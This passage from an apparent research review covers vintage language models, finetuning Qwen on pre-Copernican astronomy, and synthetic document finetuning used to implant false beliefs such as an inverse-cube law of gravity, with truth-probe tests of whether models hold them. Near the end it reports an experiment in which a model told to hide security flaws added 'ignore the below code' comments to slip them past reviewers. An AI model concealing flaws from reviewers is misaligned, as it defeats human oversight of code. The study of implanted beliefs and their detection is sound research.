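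The twin makes talkie especially useful for studying how training text affects a model. If the two disagree about a scientific question, the difference in their training text is the obvious explanation to check. So far Levine and colleagues have used the pair mainly to compare ability. They found that talkie did about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 eliminated roughly half of the overall gap.

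They suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects account for some of the rest. Software had to convert every old page from an image into text, and the output is often garbled. In their experiments, models trained on the raw output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. The software probably garbles equations more than prose, which would make physics one of the harder subjects to learn from these transcriptions.

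The tests by Luo and colleagues give an idea of how much these models know. Their own entry is TypewriterLM, which stops at 1913.

| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | School science, base model | Earlier events recalled, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |
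| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | not reported |

The last column covers only events before each model's cutoff, and an answer counts as correct only if it gives the right year and some correct information beyond what is in the question. Even talkie missed about two-thirds of these events. When such a model fails to state the physics of its day, it may not have learned that physics.

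talkie can go somewhat beyond its sources. After seeing a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, it correctly wrote a function to undo a simple cipher when it had the function that applied the cipher. The solution changed a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs from Levine and colleagues' vintage models were either single lines or small changes to an example, but the models improved slowly as they grew.

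By the end of 1930, relativity had been in print for 25 years and the new quantum mechanics for about five. The training text for talkie therefore covers the theories that replaced classical physics, so there is no reason to expect the model to reason like a physicist of 1890. Geology would give a better test of a framework that scientists later rejected. Most geologists of the time knew of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift but believed that the continents had never moved. Researchers could ask talkie and its twin why the coasts of Africa and South America match, then ask them to predict which fossils would be found on each coast.

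*Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well models represent the past, is the closest thing to a direct test of talkie's beliefs. When the test scored models by the probability they gave to authentic period answers, the base version of talkie led every category. When the models had to write answers, talkie still scored higher for authenticity than the leading modern models. Those models did far better on knowledge questions, where Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 and the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6.

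The modern model can thus describe past beliefs far better, but this doesn't show that it relies on them, because *Chronologic* tests only whether a model can represent a period. Testing whether talkie relies on the science of 1930 would require giving it problems where that science leads to a different answer from today's, without asking what people believed at the time.

Larger models may make such tests more informative. In April, Levine and colleagues were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still counted talkie among the largest vintage models. Another family, Ranke-4B, is smaller but includes versions with different training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Comparing such versions could show how a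 model's answers change as a new theory enters the training data.

### Later facts in old corpora

A vintage model can learn about events after its cutoff date if newer text slips into its corpus. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a program that searches for anachronistic phrases, but a version of talkie still learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and could name some New Deal laws. They also found that the 13-billion-parameter model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from modern books catalogued with the wrong date, or from introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books.

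Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, to the way library catalogues date journals. Catalogues often give a journal the year its series began, so later volumes can pass a filter that checks only that date. As a result, the model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The same error would be serious for a test of relativity, since a physics journal founded in 1880 could add papers from the 1920s to the training data.

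Measured leakage is small. None of the vintage models showed correct knowledge of events after their cutoffs more than 0.9 per cent of the time, even under the more lenient of two scoring rules. But this test can detect a leak only if the model retains what was in its training text, and these models retain little even about the events they were supposed to learn. Luo and colleagues add that later social values could also leak in, and would be much harder to detect than a date.

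Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts into an old page. Conversational training can also introduce modern knowledge or style. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those in a web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter and accepted an answer for training only if nearly all its words appeared in a source passage from before 1913.

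A single leaked sentence about Roosevelt does little harm to a study of old geology. Leaks are a much bigger problem for the rediscovery test, because one page on relativity could give the model the idea it is supposed to come up with on its own.

### Ignorance of a theory and rejection of it

Hla also trained a model on text from before 1905. According to its model card, *GPT-1905*, it learned Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity. The model might explain light by the aether, as Lorentz did, but it would do so without having compared that explanation with Einstein's. Lorentz knew Einstein's theory well and chose to keep defending the aether.

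This difference limits what vintage models can show about the three outcomes. A model trained on only one theory cannot compartmentalize it, because it has no other theory to switch to. Leakage cannot occur in a model trained from scratch, because there is no earlier knowledge to disturb. Vintage models are well suited to showing generalization. If a model trained without modern physics extends the aether theory correctly to a new problem, it cannot have worked backwards from the modern answer.

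Resistance to challenge also means something different for these models. When Sturgeon and colleagues told their historical characters that many experts disagreed, the underlying model could draw on the modern science it had learned in training. A pre-1905 model that kept defending the aether when told the same thing might do so only because it had learned no other explanation.

A tester could supply a rival to the aether theory by describing special relativity and the evidence for it in the prompt, then asking the model to choose between Einstein and Lorentz and use its choice in a calculation. If the model still chose the aether, the result would be more informative, provided that the model had understood relativity. That may be too hard for a model that guesses at school science. Researchers could also use older disputes, which wouldn't require teaching the model anything new. A model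 trained on text from before 1900 has probably read about both phlogiston and oxygen, and about light as particles and light as waves, so they could ask which side it takes.

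## A modern model finetuned on pre-Copernican astronomy

In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, Francesco De Bernardis, an independent researcher, finetuned a modern model on astronomy written before Copernicus. Unlike vintage models, this model had already learned modern science that conflicts with the old theory. The experiment is the closest test so far of what a knowledgeable model learns from a whole rejected framework instead of a single false fact. De Bernardis also trained a small model from random parameters to see whether it would produce the idea of a moving Earth without having read about it.

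In pre-Copernican astronomy, the Earth stands still and the heavens turn around it. One of its hardest problems was explaining why Mars, Jupiter and Saturn sometimes stop against the stars, move backward, and then resume their usual course. Greek astronomers explained this with two circles, a method Ptolemy used in his second-century *Almagest*. The planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around the Earth on a larger circle, the deferent. Copernicus recognized that the planets only appear to move backward, because we watch them from a moving Earth. But he kept epicycles in his own system (*Nicolaus Copernicus*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004).

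Copernicus thus used much of the old machinery to support a new claim. De Bernardis separates the machinery from the claim in a model's answers. The *explanatory frame* is the vocabulary and machinery used in an explanation, such as epicycles or orbits around the Sun. The *stance* is the claim made in the answer, in this case that the Earth either stands still at the centre (geocentric) or moves (heliocentric).

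### A small model trained from scratch

The astronomy corpus consists of English translations of classical and medieval works. It includes Ptolemy's *Almagest*, several books by Aristotle, and Johannes de Sacrobosco's medieval textbook, the *Sphere*. Some works, such as Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, are mainly about other subjects. Translators often add notes about modern astronomy, so De Bernardis used a program to delete passages that mentioned Copernicus, the Earth's orbit and similar topics.

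The small model has 110 million parameters. It first learned English from 2,851 documents in Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books, filtered to remove as much astronomy as possible. De Bernardis then trained a copy further on a mixture of 80 per cent old astronomy and 20 per cent general text, and compared it with the original.

Both versions continued 112 unfinished sentences, 15 times each. One began, "When Mars, Jupiter, or Saturn seem to reverse their course for a time". The sentences fell into four equal groups: astronomy, declarative statements, questions and general prompts. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled a continuation geocentric if it clearly favoured a central or motionless Earth, and ambiguous if it discussed astronomy without taking a consistent position.

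Training on geocentric astronomy made the small model slightly less geocentric. The share of geocentric continuations fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent, while the share of ambiguous ones rose from 41.0 to 54.8 per cent. De Bernardis concludes that the model mainly picked up the cautious style of the old scholars. The share of continuations with at least one hedge, such as "it would seem", rose from 11.6 to 20.2 per cent, which supports this conclusion.

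Ambiguous continuations probably also became more common because the model wrote about astronomy more often after training on so much of it, and a continuation had to contain some astronomy to count as ambiguous. The geocentric, ambiguous and moving-Earth labels together covered about 49 per cent of continuations before the astronomy training and 61 per cent after it. Most of the additional ambiguous continuations may therefore have replaced text unrelated to astronomy rather than text that took a clear position.

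Neither version wrote well enough to show that it had learned a theory. The judge rated about 94 per cent of the continuations as only partly coherent. One about Saturn and Jupiter suddenly includes the statement that "the whole earth moves on its axis". De Bernardis treats such sentences as recombinations of patterns in the training text, assuming that the filter had removed every statement of the idea.

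That assumption is doubtful, because ancient astronomers discussed a moving Earth in order to reject it. MacTutor's *Ptolemy's hypotheses of astronomy* reproduces a passage of the *Almagest* about thinkers who suppose that the heavens are still and the Earth turns once a day. Ptolemy concedes that the stars might look the same, but objects that the turning Earth would outrun the clouds, so nobody would ever see one drift east. Aristotle reports in *On the Heavens* that the Pythagoreans believed the Earth circled a central fire. A filter designed to catch Copernican ideas may have missed both passages. They cannot be the only source of the model's references to a moving Earth, though, because the version without astronomy training produced them even more often (in 8.3 against 5.7 per cent of continuations). Some of these references probably came from remarks in ordinary books.

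### Qwen before and after finetuning

For the second phase, De Bernardis used QLoRA to finetune Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model with about 7 billion parameters. The model's original training data almost certainly covered both Ptolemy and Copernicus. QLoRA is a variant of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen parameters less precisely. Each training step covered up to 16 passages of 512 tokens, so 1,000 steps covered up to about 8 million tokens.

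The finetuned model and the original each continued the same 112 sentences five times, giving 560 answers per model. This time the judge labelled frame and stance separately. An answer had a premodern frame if it explained things with celestial spheres, epicycles or similar mechanisms, and a modern frame if it used orbits around the Sun. An answer with a premodern frame could still be heliocentric or take no stance.

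| Share of answers | Original Qwen | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentric | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Heliocentric | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Premodern frame | 30.9% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric, among premodern answers | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Heliocentric, among premodern answers | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Heliocentric, among modern answers | 68.7% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

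The paper gives two figures for how often the original Qwen used the premodern frame, 35.2 per cent in one table and 30.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be the right one for this analysis, because it matches the average of the four groups of prompts and the higher one leads to a contradiction. If 35.2 per cent of answers were premodern and 24.3 per cent of those were geocentric, premodern geocentric answers would make up 8.6 per cent of the total, but only 8.2 per cent of all answers were geocentric.

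After finetuning, Qwen gave nearly twice as many geocentric answers. De Bernardis asks whether this happened because the model used the old frame more often or because it became more geocentric when using it. Elementary probability separates the two:

**P(geocentric) = P(geocentric | premodern) × P(premodern) + P(geocentric | not premodern) × P(not premodern)**

The vertical bar means "given that the answer is". Answers outside the premodern frame were almost never geocentric, so the second half of the sum is close to zero and the first half gives nearly the whole result:

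- Before finetuning: 0.243 × 0.309 ≈ 0.075
- After 1,000 steps: 0.235 × 0.654 ≈ 0.154

These products are close to the observed 8.2 and 15.9 per cent. Almost all the change comes from the second factor, the probability of using the premodern frame, which more than doubled. The chance that a premodern answer was geocentric stayed at about 24 per cent.

De Bernardis concludes that Qwen could already write like a medieval astronomer, and that finetuning made it do so more often without changing the claims it made in that style. The original model's answers support the first conclusion, since it described a great sphere revolving around the Earth before finetuning when given a suitably old-fashioned opening. The second is what one might expect from the training objective, because every text in the finetuning corpus was old, and a model could lower its loss on all of them by predicting every text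 as if it came from an old book.

The separate groups of prompts show little sign of opposite changes that cancelled out to keep the average constant. Dividing the geocentric share by the premodern share roughly estimates how often premodern answers were geocentric in each group. This rate fell from about 35 to 31 per cent for astronomy prompts and from 34 to 27 per cent for declarative ones, and rose from 15 to 16 per cent for questions. The general prompts produced too few premodern answers to compare. Finetuning therefore did not make premodern answers noticeably more geocentric in any of the other three groups.

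### The disappearance of the moving Earth

The heliocentric answers fit this account less well. Before finetuning, 12.7 per cent of Qwen's premodern answers were heliocentric, but after 1,000 steps only 2.2 per cent were. The number of heliocentric answers fell from about 22 to about 8, even though the total number of premodern answers rose from 173 to 366.

If finetuning had changed only the choice of frame, 12.7 per cent of premodern answers would still have been heliocentric. Heliocentric premodern answers alone would then have made up 8.3 per cent of all answers, but heliocentric answers from all frames combined made up 2.7 per cent.

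De Bernardis acknowledges the sharp fall in heliocentric answers and observes that ambiguous answers replaced them, with no matching rise in geocentric claims. But a fall in claims that the Earth moves is also a change in stance. Among premodern answers that took a side, the geocentric share rose from about 66 to 91 per cent. The conclusion that stance within the frame stayed the same therefore holds only for geocentric claims.

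One could defend the original conclusion by dividing the premodern frame more finely. The old astronomy in Qwen's pretraining data probably included Copernicus, whose books combine epicycles with a moving Earth. The finetuning corpus stops before Copernicus, so training on it may have moved Qwen from a mixture of medieval and Renaissance astronomy towards the medieval part, where hardly anyone defended a moving Earth. This would still be a change of frame, but a smaller one. A researcher could test this by having the finetuned model continue passages in the manner of Copernicus or Kepler. If its continuations described a moving Earth as often as the original Qwen's did, finetuning would have changed only which kind of old book the model tended to imitate.

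The share of modern answers that were heliocentric was 68.7 per cent before finetuning and 66.7 per cent after. The second figure is based on at most about 22 modern answers, because only about 15 of the finetuned model's 560 answers were heliocentric in any frame. The finetuned Qwen used the modern frame too rarely for the experiment to show how firmly it held to modern astronomy within that frame.

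### How far to trust the labels

Frame and stance are not independent, because of how they are defined. The judge identified the premodern frame by looking for celestial spheres and epicycles, and most authors who wrote about them put the Earth at the centre. An answer that clearly puts the Earth at the centre will almost always use some of these concepts, which helps explain why geocentric answers outside the premodern frame were so rare.

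De Bernardis replies that if the labels alone connected frame and stance, the two should have changed about equally often. De Bernardis checked this by pairing each of the original model's answers with an answer from the finetuned model to the same prompt. The frame changed from modern to premodern in 25.2 per cent of pairs, but the stance changed from heliocentric to geocentric in only 3.4 per cent, so a premodern frame did not automatically come with a geocentric claim. But counting only complete reversals is a strict way to measure changes in stance. In 17.9 per cent of pairs, the Earth moved in the original model's answer but not in the finetuned model's, and the opposite happened in 5.4 per cent. By that measure, stance changed almost as often as frame.

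The statistical test treats all 560 pairs as independent, although five came from each prompt and were probably similar. De Bernardis avoided this problem with the small model by averaging the results for each prompt first. The lack of independence hardly matters for the frame, where 141 pairs changed in one direction and 9 in the other. The result for reversals of stance is less certain, because there were only 19 in one direction and 2 in the other, and a few unusual prompts could account for most of them.

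Two of the published examples show that the judge sometimes applied the labels loosely. In its answer about the great sphere, the original Qwen wrote that the common people know of it "only by hearsay" and called the idea "the popular opinion". The judge labelled this geocentric, although an author could report the opinion without sharing it. In the other example, the finetuned model explained the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac by "the motion of the earth", then described the Earth turning on its axis. The judge labelled this answer heliocentric and premodern. But an Earth that only turns on its axis could still be at the centre of the universe, and the answer contains no spheres or epicycles, so the premodern label probably came from its old-fashioned prose.

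De Bernardis therefore repeated the analysis with stricter instructions. An answer in an old-fashioned style now counted as premodern only if it also used premodern mechanisms to explain something, and an answer had to commit more clearly to an Earth-centred cosmos to be labelled geocentric. The premodern share was lower than in the first analysis, but finetuning still raised it from about 23 to 56 per cent. The overall geocentric share rose from about 8 to 19 per cent, while the geocentric share of premodern answers barely changed, from about 32 to 33 per cent.

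This is good evidence that finetuning changed more than the prose style, and that the stable geocentric rate does not depend on one wording of the instructions. It does not settle the problem of definition, because the stricter instructions tie the frame even more closely to an Earth-centred cosmos. De Bernardis also doesn't give the heliocentric rate for premodern answers under these labels, which is the number most needed because it was the one that changed under the first set of labels.

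Human judges would not be a simple remedy. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked three experts whether language models' answers could plausibly date from 1914. The experts found the task difficult and agreed 79 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

The same study suggests caution about automatic judges. After finetuning on passages from 1905 to 1914, GPT-4o-mini wrote continuations that a program for estimating dates could hardly distinguish from real ones. Human experts did better in a different test, where they saw one authentic passage alongside three model answers. They identified the authentic passage 56 per cent of the time and chose the finetuned model's answer 30 per cent. Although the program estimated dates rather than labelling theories, its result shows that an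 automatic judge can respond to surface features that a model easily learns to imitate.

### Untested questions in modern English

De Bernardis chose an old-fashioned style for all of the prompts to suit the small model, and kept it for Qwen so that both phases would use the same sentences. As a result, even the original Qwen used the premodern frame in almost a third of its answers. The experiment therefore shows what finetuning does when the wording of a prompt already favors the old astronomy, but not whether the finetuned model would answer an ordinary modern question by saying that the Sun goes around the Earth.

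Compartmentalization therefore remains untested, since showing it requires asking the same thing in both old-fashioned and modern prose. Qwen may use the old astronomy only when the prose is old-fashioned, or it may use it everywhere. The test also only had the model continue sentences. Researchers have asked other models direct questions about implanted facts and challenged their answers, but nobody did either here.

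An example from another model suggests that old astronomy can appear in answers to plain questions. Pclanglais's *MonadGPT* is a conversational model finetuned on 11,000 texts, mostly from the early modern period. Asked in ordinary English for the planets of the solar system, it lists the Sun and the Moon among them and leaves out the Earth. But this is one of a few examples the developer picked to show off the model, and the recommended setup includes an instruction to act as a seventeenth-century chatbot and use archaic language. With that instruction in place, the answer could be role-play. Learning how the finetuning changed the model's ordinary answers would require asking the question many times without the instruction.

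*Chronologic* offers indirect evidence that this kind of finetuning affects style more than knowledge. It trained Qwen2.5-7B further on 14.6 million tokens from books published between 1875 and 1924. Scored by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, the model improved from 8.6 to 36.2 per cent on questions that required filling a gap in a period text, but fell from 37.0 to 34.4 per cent on questions of knowledge and inference.

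GPT-4.1 changed in a similar way after finetuning on 340 examples. Its score for matching the style of a given date rose from 65.8 to 98.9, while its knowledge score fell from 68.9 to 62.7, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But these books do not teach a single rejected theory. The questions also name the period that the answer should fit, which leaves the same gap as the cosmology prompts.

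The general prompts in De Bernardis's experiment provide a little evidence about leakage. They seldom led to astronomy, and finetuning did not change this much. The share of premodern answers rose from 3.6 to 7.1 per cent for general prompts, and from 38.5 to 90.0 per cent for questions. The shift towards the old frame was therefore small for general prompts, although De Bernardis describes it as strong in every group. The old cosmology apparently did not come up very often in answers on other subjects. The judge labelled only astronomical content, so the experiment could not detect other kinds of leakage, such as a return to ancient medicine.

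It also leaves open whether Qwen can reason with the old theory. A model can write fluently about epicycles without being able to use them to predict anything. An invented planet would be a better test of this than the phases of Venus. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus is always nearer to us than the Sun is, so it should never look almost full. Nobody could check this before the telescope, but Galileo famously used it against Ptolemy, and Qwen could repeat his argument from a history book. For an invented planet, a tester could give the sizes and speeds of its two circles and ask, in plain modern English, when it will next appear to move backwards. A correct answer would show that the model can calculate with epicycles. To find out whether it also relies on them, the tester would have to supply only observations of the planet and let the model choose the theory.

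## A false law of gravity taught through synthetic documents

De Bernardis could choose which old books to train on but could not change their contents, whereas researchers who write their own training text control every claim in it. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, called *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF). A language model writes thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, and the researchers then finetune a model on those documents. Six months later, Slocum and colleagues tested the method more strictly.

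Both groups taught models that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. In their invented history, Isaac Newton published this law in the *Principia* in 1687. The law is one false claim rather than a whole rejected theory, but it is their most useful example here because anyone can calculate what else would have to change if it were true.

### What the false law implies

Newton's law gives the force between two masses as F = Gm₁m₂/r². The false law replaces r² with r³, so doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

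For a planet on a circular orbit, the Sun's pull has to supply an acceleration of v²/r, where v is the planet's speed. The planet's year, T, is the length of the orbit divided by that speed, or 2πr/v. Writing ∝ for "is proportional to", the two laws give:

- **Inverse square:** v²/r ∝ 1/r², so v ∝ 1/√r and T ∝ r^(3/2)
- **Inverse cube:** v²/r ∝ 1/r³, so v ∝ 1/r and T ∝ r²

If the Earth's year stays the same, a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth would take 4² = 16 years to complete an orbit under the false law, but 4^(3/2) = 8 years under the real one. Neptune, about 30 times as far out as the Earth, would take roughly 900 years instead of 165.

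Under an inverse-cube law, keeping the Earth's year the same requires a new value for G. If the Sun and the Earth kept their masses, the Moon would then go around the Earth in about 33 hours instead of 27 days. Making the Earth about 390 times lighter would restore the month, but the Earth would then be much less dense than cork. The law also makes it impossible for a planet to repeatedly move closer to the Sun and then farther away, as the Earth does every year.

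The sentence "gravity follows an inverse-cube law" doesn't specify which other facts would change. If several writers received only that sentence, one might leave Neptune's year at 165 years, another might lengthen it, and a third might change the mass of the Earth. Their documents would state the same law but contradict one another on other facts. Krestnikov's small models assigned lower probability to errors that varied in this way than to errors that followed one rule.

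### From one description to 40,000 documents

To avoid such contradictions, Wang and colleagues begin with a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds. Slocum and colleagues publish an example for the claim that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. It includes an invented discoverer named Elena Marconi, a psychological mechanism, an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans, and a hedge fund that has profited from the discovery.

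The rest of the process is mostly automatic:

1. A language model condenses the universe context into a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, it lists types of documents that might mention it. For gravity, these could include textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. It turns each type into specific ideas, such as a textbook chapter on the orbits of comets.
4. It writes several documents for each idea, with the universe context in front of it so that they stay consistent.
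5. It criticizes and revises each document once.

Slocum and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to generate 40,000 documents for each claim. At about 500 tokens each, the documents for one claim came to 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and put the same short tag at the top of every synthetic document, excluding the tag from the loss. Both steps make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated answers. They then used LoRA to finetune Meta's chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on the mixture.

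The model is trained only to predict the text of documents, with no examples of it answering questions about gravity, so any effect on its conversations is already a modest form of generalization. Slocum and colleagues also found that models trained only on English documents endorsed the false claims just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

Researchers still use much the same method. *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* mostly follows the pipeline of Slocum and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the documents. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models this way in 2026, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

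### How far the models used the claims

Wang and colleagues tested belief with two kinds of multiple-choice question, open questions, and a comparison in which the model read descriptions of the true and false worlds and chose which was real. Slocum and colleagues added harder tests to measure *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks (generality), kept it when challenged (robustness), and represented it internally the way it represents true statements.

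They implanted 24 claims, one per model, and sorted them by how implausible a model would find them beforehand.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | A US tariff plan announced in April 2025 never took effect |
| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
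| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

To test how broadly the models applied a false claim, the researchers set tasks where the claim mattered but the question did not mention it. One model had learned that cakes are baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The last task required several steps of reasoning, because a hotter oven would wear out sooner and so raise maintenance costs.

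The finetuned models usually relied on the false claims in the practical tasks, except in the egregious class. They also used these claims in indirect reasoning and estimates.

A model can use a claim from its training without deriving anything new from it. In the published transcripts, the researchers asked the Fibonacci model whether a finance degree should require psychology courses. It recommended them, citing Marconi's research, the brain scans, the hedge fund and the 14 million trades, all of which come from the universe context. The model recognized that this material was relevant, but it could answer by recalling the story, whereas a model that gave 16 years for the distant planet would have to calculate the answer unless a training document happened to contain it. The paper includes no transcripts from the gravity model, so readers cannot check how the false law came to affect its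 estimates about planets around other stars.

Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false account. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so a high score describes only the answers that fitted one account or the other. For events after the training data ended, even the original model often favoured the false version, because the researchers had picked surprising true events. Scores on those events are therefore weaker evidence that the documents had any effect.

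### How the models responded to challenges

In one robustness test, the researchers told each model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should reason from common sense and first principles. This made the models only slightly less likely to endorse the claims. In another test, Claude argued against the claim for four turns. Most of the models kept endorsing their claims, although they did so less consistently for some of the egregious claims.

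The Kansas model gave such a defence when Claude objected that so narrow a vote, 52 to 48 per cent, could hardly have changed the law at once. The model replied that turnout in rural counties had been unexpectedly high and that an existing ban had taken effect automatically. Both details came from the universe context. The connected story thus helped the model answer objections, just as a theory gives its defenders more material for a reply than a bare assertion does.

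Slocum and colleagues also pointed out facts that conflicted with the implanted claims, but the models rarely gave up those claims. They often answered that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", without explaining how both things could be true. The chemists who gave phlogiston negative weight at least proposed a definite change to their theory that others could examine.

Longer reasoning made little difference to the model's endorsement of false claims either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. They varied the number of reasoning steps and even asked it to imagine that it was thinking for a full working day. The model switched between the true and false accounts within a single chain of reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases. Most switches were towards the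 truth for egregious claims, but towards the false account for more plausible ones. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself beyond that length.

Evidence changed the models' answers more than argument did. The models endorsed the false claims much less when a simulated web search returned a full description of the true world. A search result supporting the false claim swayed the original model about as strongly in the opposite direction, so this drop does not show that the implanted beliefs were unusually weak. Still, a model working with real search results might not keep an implanted belief for long.

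### One law for solving problems and another for judging them

The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the false law of gravity used the law in calculations but rejected it when asked for a critique. Wang and colleagues had already seen a similar inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After finetuning, it used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem but chose the inverse-square law when shown descriptions of both and asked which was true.

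Both models relied on the law in some tasks but not in others, apparently depending on whether the request drew attention to the possibility that the law was false.

The researchers used a leading question: they told the model that another model with false beliefs had written the text, then asked what was wrong with it. The model might have found fault with any law of gravity. But a leading question evidently isn't enough to produce the truth, because the Kansas model received the same sort of request and failed to find the error. It raised a confused point about the six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. The gravity model probably succeeded because its pretraining data included the inverse-square law many times, and finetuning had not erased what it learned from them. A useful control would be to have the gravity model criticize a text that states the correct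 law. If it called that law false as well, its success in the original test would be much weaker evidence that it had retained the correct law.

A different experiment suggests that a model can act on a claim it would reject if asked. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. They also used SDF to teach it that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". When the model saw the true and false accounts together, it nearly always recognized this claim as false, but it still sometimes added such comments to its code, apparently to conceal the flaws.

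The model could act this way without being inconsistent. An extra comment has no downside, so it could be worth adding even if the chance that reviewers skip the code is small. The model may also have treated the claim as part of the scenario, since stating the claim in the prompt was enough to produce the same behaviour. Acting on a small chance explains the physics problems less well, because a model that gave the inverse-cube law a low probability would have had no reason to calculate with it.

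*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that whether a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content and less on whether it came from SDF or pretraining. The gravity results are compatible with this, since the method was the same for every claim but the model's belief varied with context most clearly when the claim contradicted something it knew well. By this argument, a model would be likely to compartmentalize a rejected scientific theory, because the theory conflicts with modern science at so many points.

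### The problem of pretending

An independent researcher repeated the four tests of Wang and colleagues with a false claim about honey spoiling. After finetuning on 10,000 documents, Llama 3.3 70B scored about as well as expected from the original results for egregious claims. But the unmodified model scored 100 per cent on all four tests when instructed to pretend that the claim was true, and close to 100 per cent when also warned that it had learned something false.

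The replication shows that the finetuned models would have scored just as high on these tests if they had been pretending to believe the false law, so high scores cannot distinguish belief from pretence. It does not show that they were pretending, since nobody had told them to.

By contrast, Slocum and colleagues' pretending model often retracted its claims when told to scrutinize its reasoning. The wording of the instruction may explain the difference in results, so such warnings are an unreliable way to expose role-play.

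A better test gives the model a reason to stop pretending. Slocum and colleagues described situations in which a false answer would cause real harm, so the model's training to avoid harm would work against the pretence. For subtle errors and events before the training cutoff, the pretending model endorsed the claims far less than the finetuned model did. This is some of the best evidence that SDF does more than teach a role, but the finetuned model had no such advantage on the egregious claims, which include the false law of gravity.

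### What truth probes found

Behavioural tests might miss a difference between a model's output and its internal representations, so both groups also used truth probes. An ordinary truth probe is trained on simple statements unrelated to the implanted claim. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish, then tested it on statements about cities and the sizes of numbers, where it was right about 95 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues used 200 statements that assigned real things to categories, such as calling an airline a company.

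They then applied the probe to the implanted claims. For gravity, they could give the model the same question about the equation twice, once followed by the inverse-square formula and once by the inverse-cube formula. They counted the implantation as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. The success rate was high for most claims but not for the most egregious ones.

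An ordinary probe can miss a difference because its training statements did not reveal it. An *adversarial probe* is more likely to detect the difference because it is also trained on implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 topics that they had not implanted, trained a probe on statements from 59 of the 60 topics, and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for every topic.

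The linear probe identified the subtle and egregious falsehoods. It could not tell real knowledge from the false claims about any of the events after the training data ended, or about three of the five earlier events.

Without the 20 true claims, a probe could identify the false claims just from traces of recent training on synthetic text. When the researchers left the true claims out, the probe detected more of the false earlier events, so SDF evidently leaves such traces.

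Even with this safeguard, a detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the false claims. To find out what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into components that people can often interpret. Some components responded to false statements, some to hypothetical scenarios, and others to whether something was normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web pages, because the model that wrote them tended to present the false claims as remarkable discoveries. The probe may therefore have learned to detect claims presented as surprising, which a model could still believe, just as a person can believe a fact they remember as surprising.

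Disbelief is the more likely explanation for the egregious claims, since the models often rejected these claims when asked to judge them. The explanation is less clear for the subtle errors, because the probe could distinguish them from true statements but the models usually defended them.

Wang and colleagues suggest an even stricter standard, in which researchers finetune the model itself to separate true beliefs from implanted ones. A model that still couldn't tell them apart would have lost the distinction in a much stronger sense.

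### Which documents worked best

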